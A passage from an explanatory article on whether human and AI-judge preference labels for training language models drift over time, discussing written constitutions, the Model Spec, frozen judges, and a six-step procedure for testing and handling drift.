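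Narrower questions can make human labels more stable too. Nie and colleagues always asked annotators whether a reply was a needless refusal and whether it repeated a template, even as their other questions changed. People can still change their minds about which refusals are needless, but these judgments can drift less than judgments about which reply is more engaging.

Written principles can replace some labels on matters that are harder to check. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution, a statement of the values meant to guide Claude, directly in training, including to produce synthetic data and rank responses. A written text stays the same when raters get tired or habits change, which is an advantage for rules that shouldn't follow public taste, such as the constitution's ban on helping to make bioweapons.

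On matters of taste, a document records what its writers wanted when they wrote it. Anthropic published its first constitution in May 2023 and a new one in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude had struggled to apply the earlier guidelines to new situations. The replacement is therefore evidence that the old text had become inadequate, but not that preferences had changed.

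OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that it has changed substantially since 2024 as the company learned more about users' preferences and needs. These revisions let the rules follow real changes in what people want, but they also reopen the feedback loop, since those users have been talking to OpenAI's models. This loop is slower than training on thumbs-up ratings, and people review each change. It is also easier to inspect, because preference datasets rarely come with a revision history, whereas OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a plan to publish new versions regularly in a public repository, where anyone can compare them.

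An AI judge adds another fixed estimate of what users want. Suppose the principle is "be as brief as the question allows", and a judge trained in 2024 favors three sentences for a question about a kettle. If users in 2026 expect a page with headings, the principle may still be sound while the judge's standard for brevity is out of date. If the judge's weights and instructions are frozen, its labels won't drift, so they can't be used to detect drift in users' preferences. If the developer installs a new judge, the labels may jump even though users' preferences haven't changed.

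Using written principles or AI judges therefore still means assuming that preferences are stationary until someone decides to revise the document or replace the judge. Checkable rewards come closer to removing this assumption, but only for the part of a task that a program can check.

### Deciding whether to model drift

A developer with old and new labels could proceed as follows:

1. **Separate the labels by what determines the answer.** Pool the results of checks that a program can repeat. Recheck factual labels if the facts may have changed. Apply the remaining steps to labels that depend on taste or values.
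2. **Set a tolerable shift before looking at the results.** For estimating a win rate, use the pooling formula with the actual numbers of old and new labels. If only the ranking matters, work out how large a shift would reverse it.
3. **Have current raters judge a random sample of old pairs again.** Keep the instructions and screen the same, and use repeated labels from the first period as the baseline for noise. Without drift, about 700 independent labels per period, spread over many near-even pairs, estimate the average shift to within about 5 points. Test individual pairs as well, since opposite shifts can cancel out.
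4. **Compare the whole confidence interval with the tolerable shift.** If the interval lies inside the limit, pool the labels. If it lies outside, fit the periods separately or give recent labels more weight. If it crosses the limit, fit the reward model both ways and collect more labels wherever the two versions lead to different decisions. Discounting is a reasonable precaution when labels are plentiful, since NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO in tests without drift.
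5. **Look for the cause before following a shift.** Check for changes in the raters, instructions and tools, and compare people who have used the model a lot with people who haven't. Reword some questions too. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving suitably adjusted weight to answers that are only partly consistent, because they may still contain useful information.
6. **Repeat the check before each new round of training**, and whenever the vendor, the AI judge or the written principles change.
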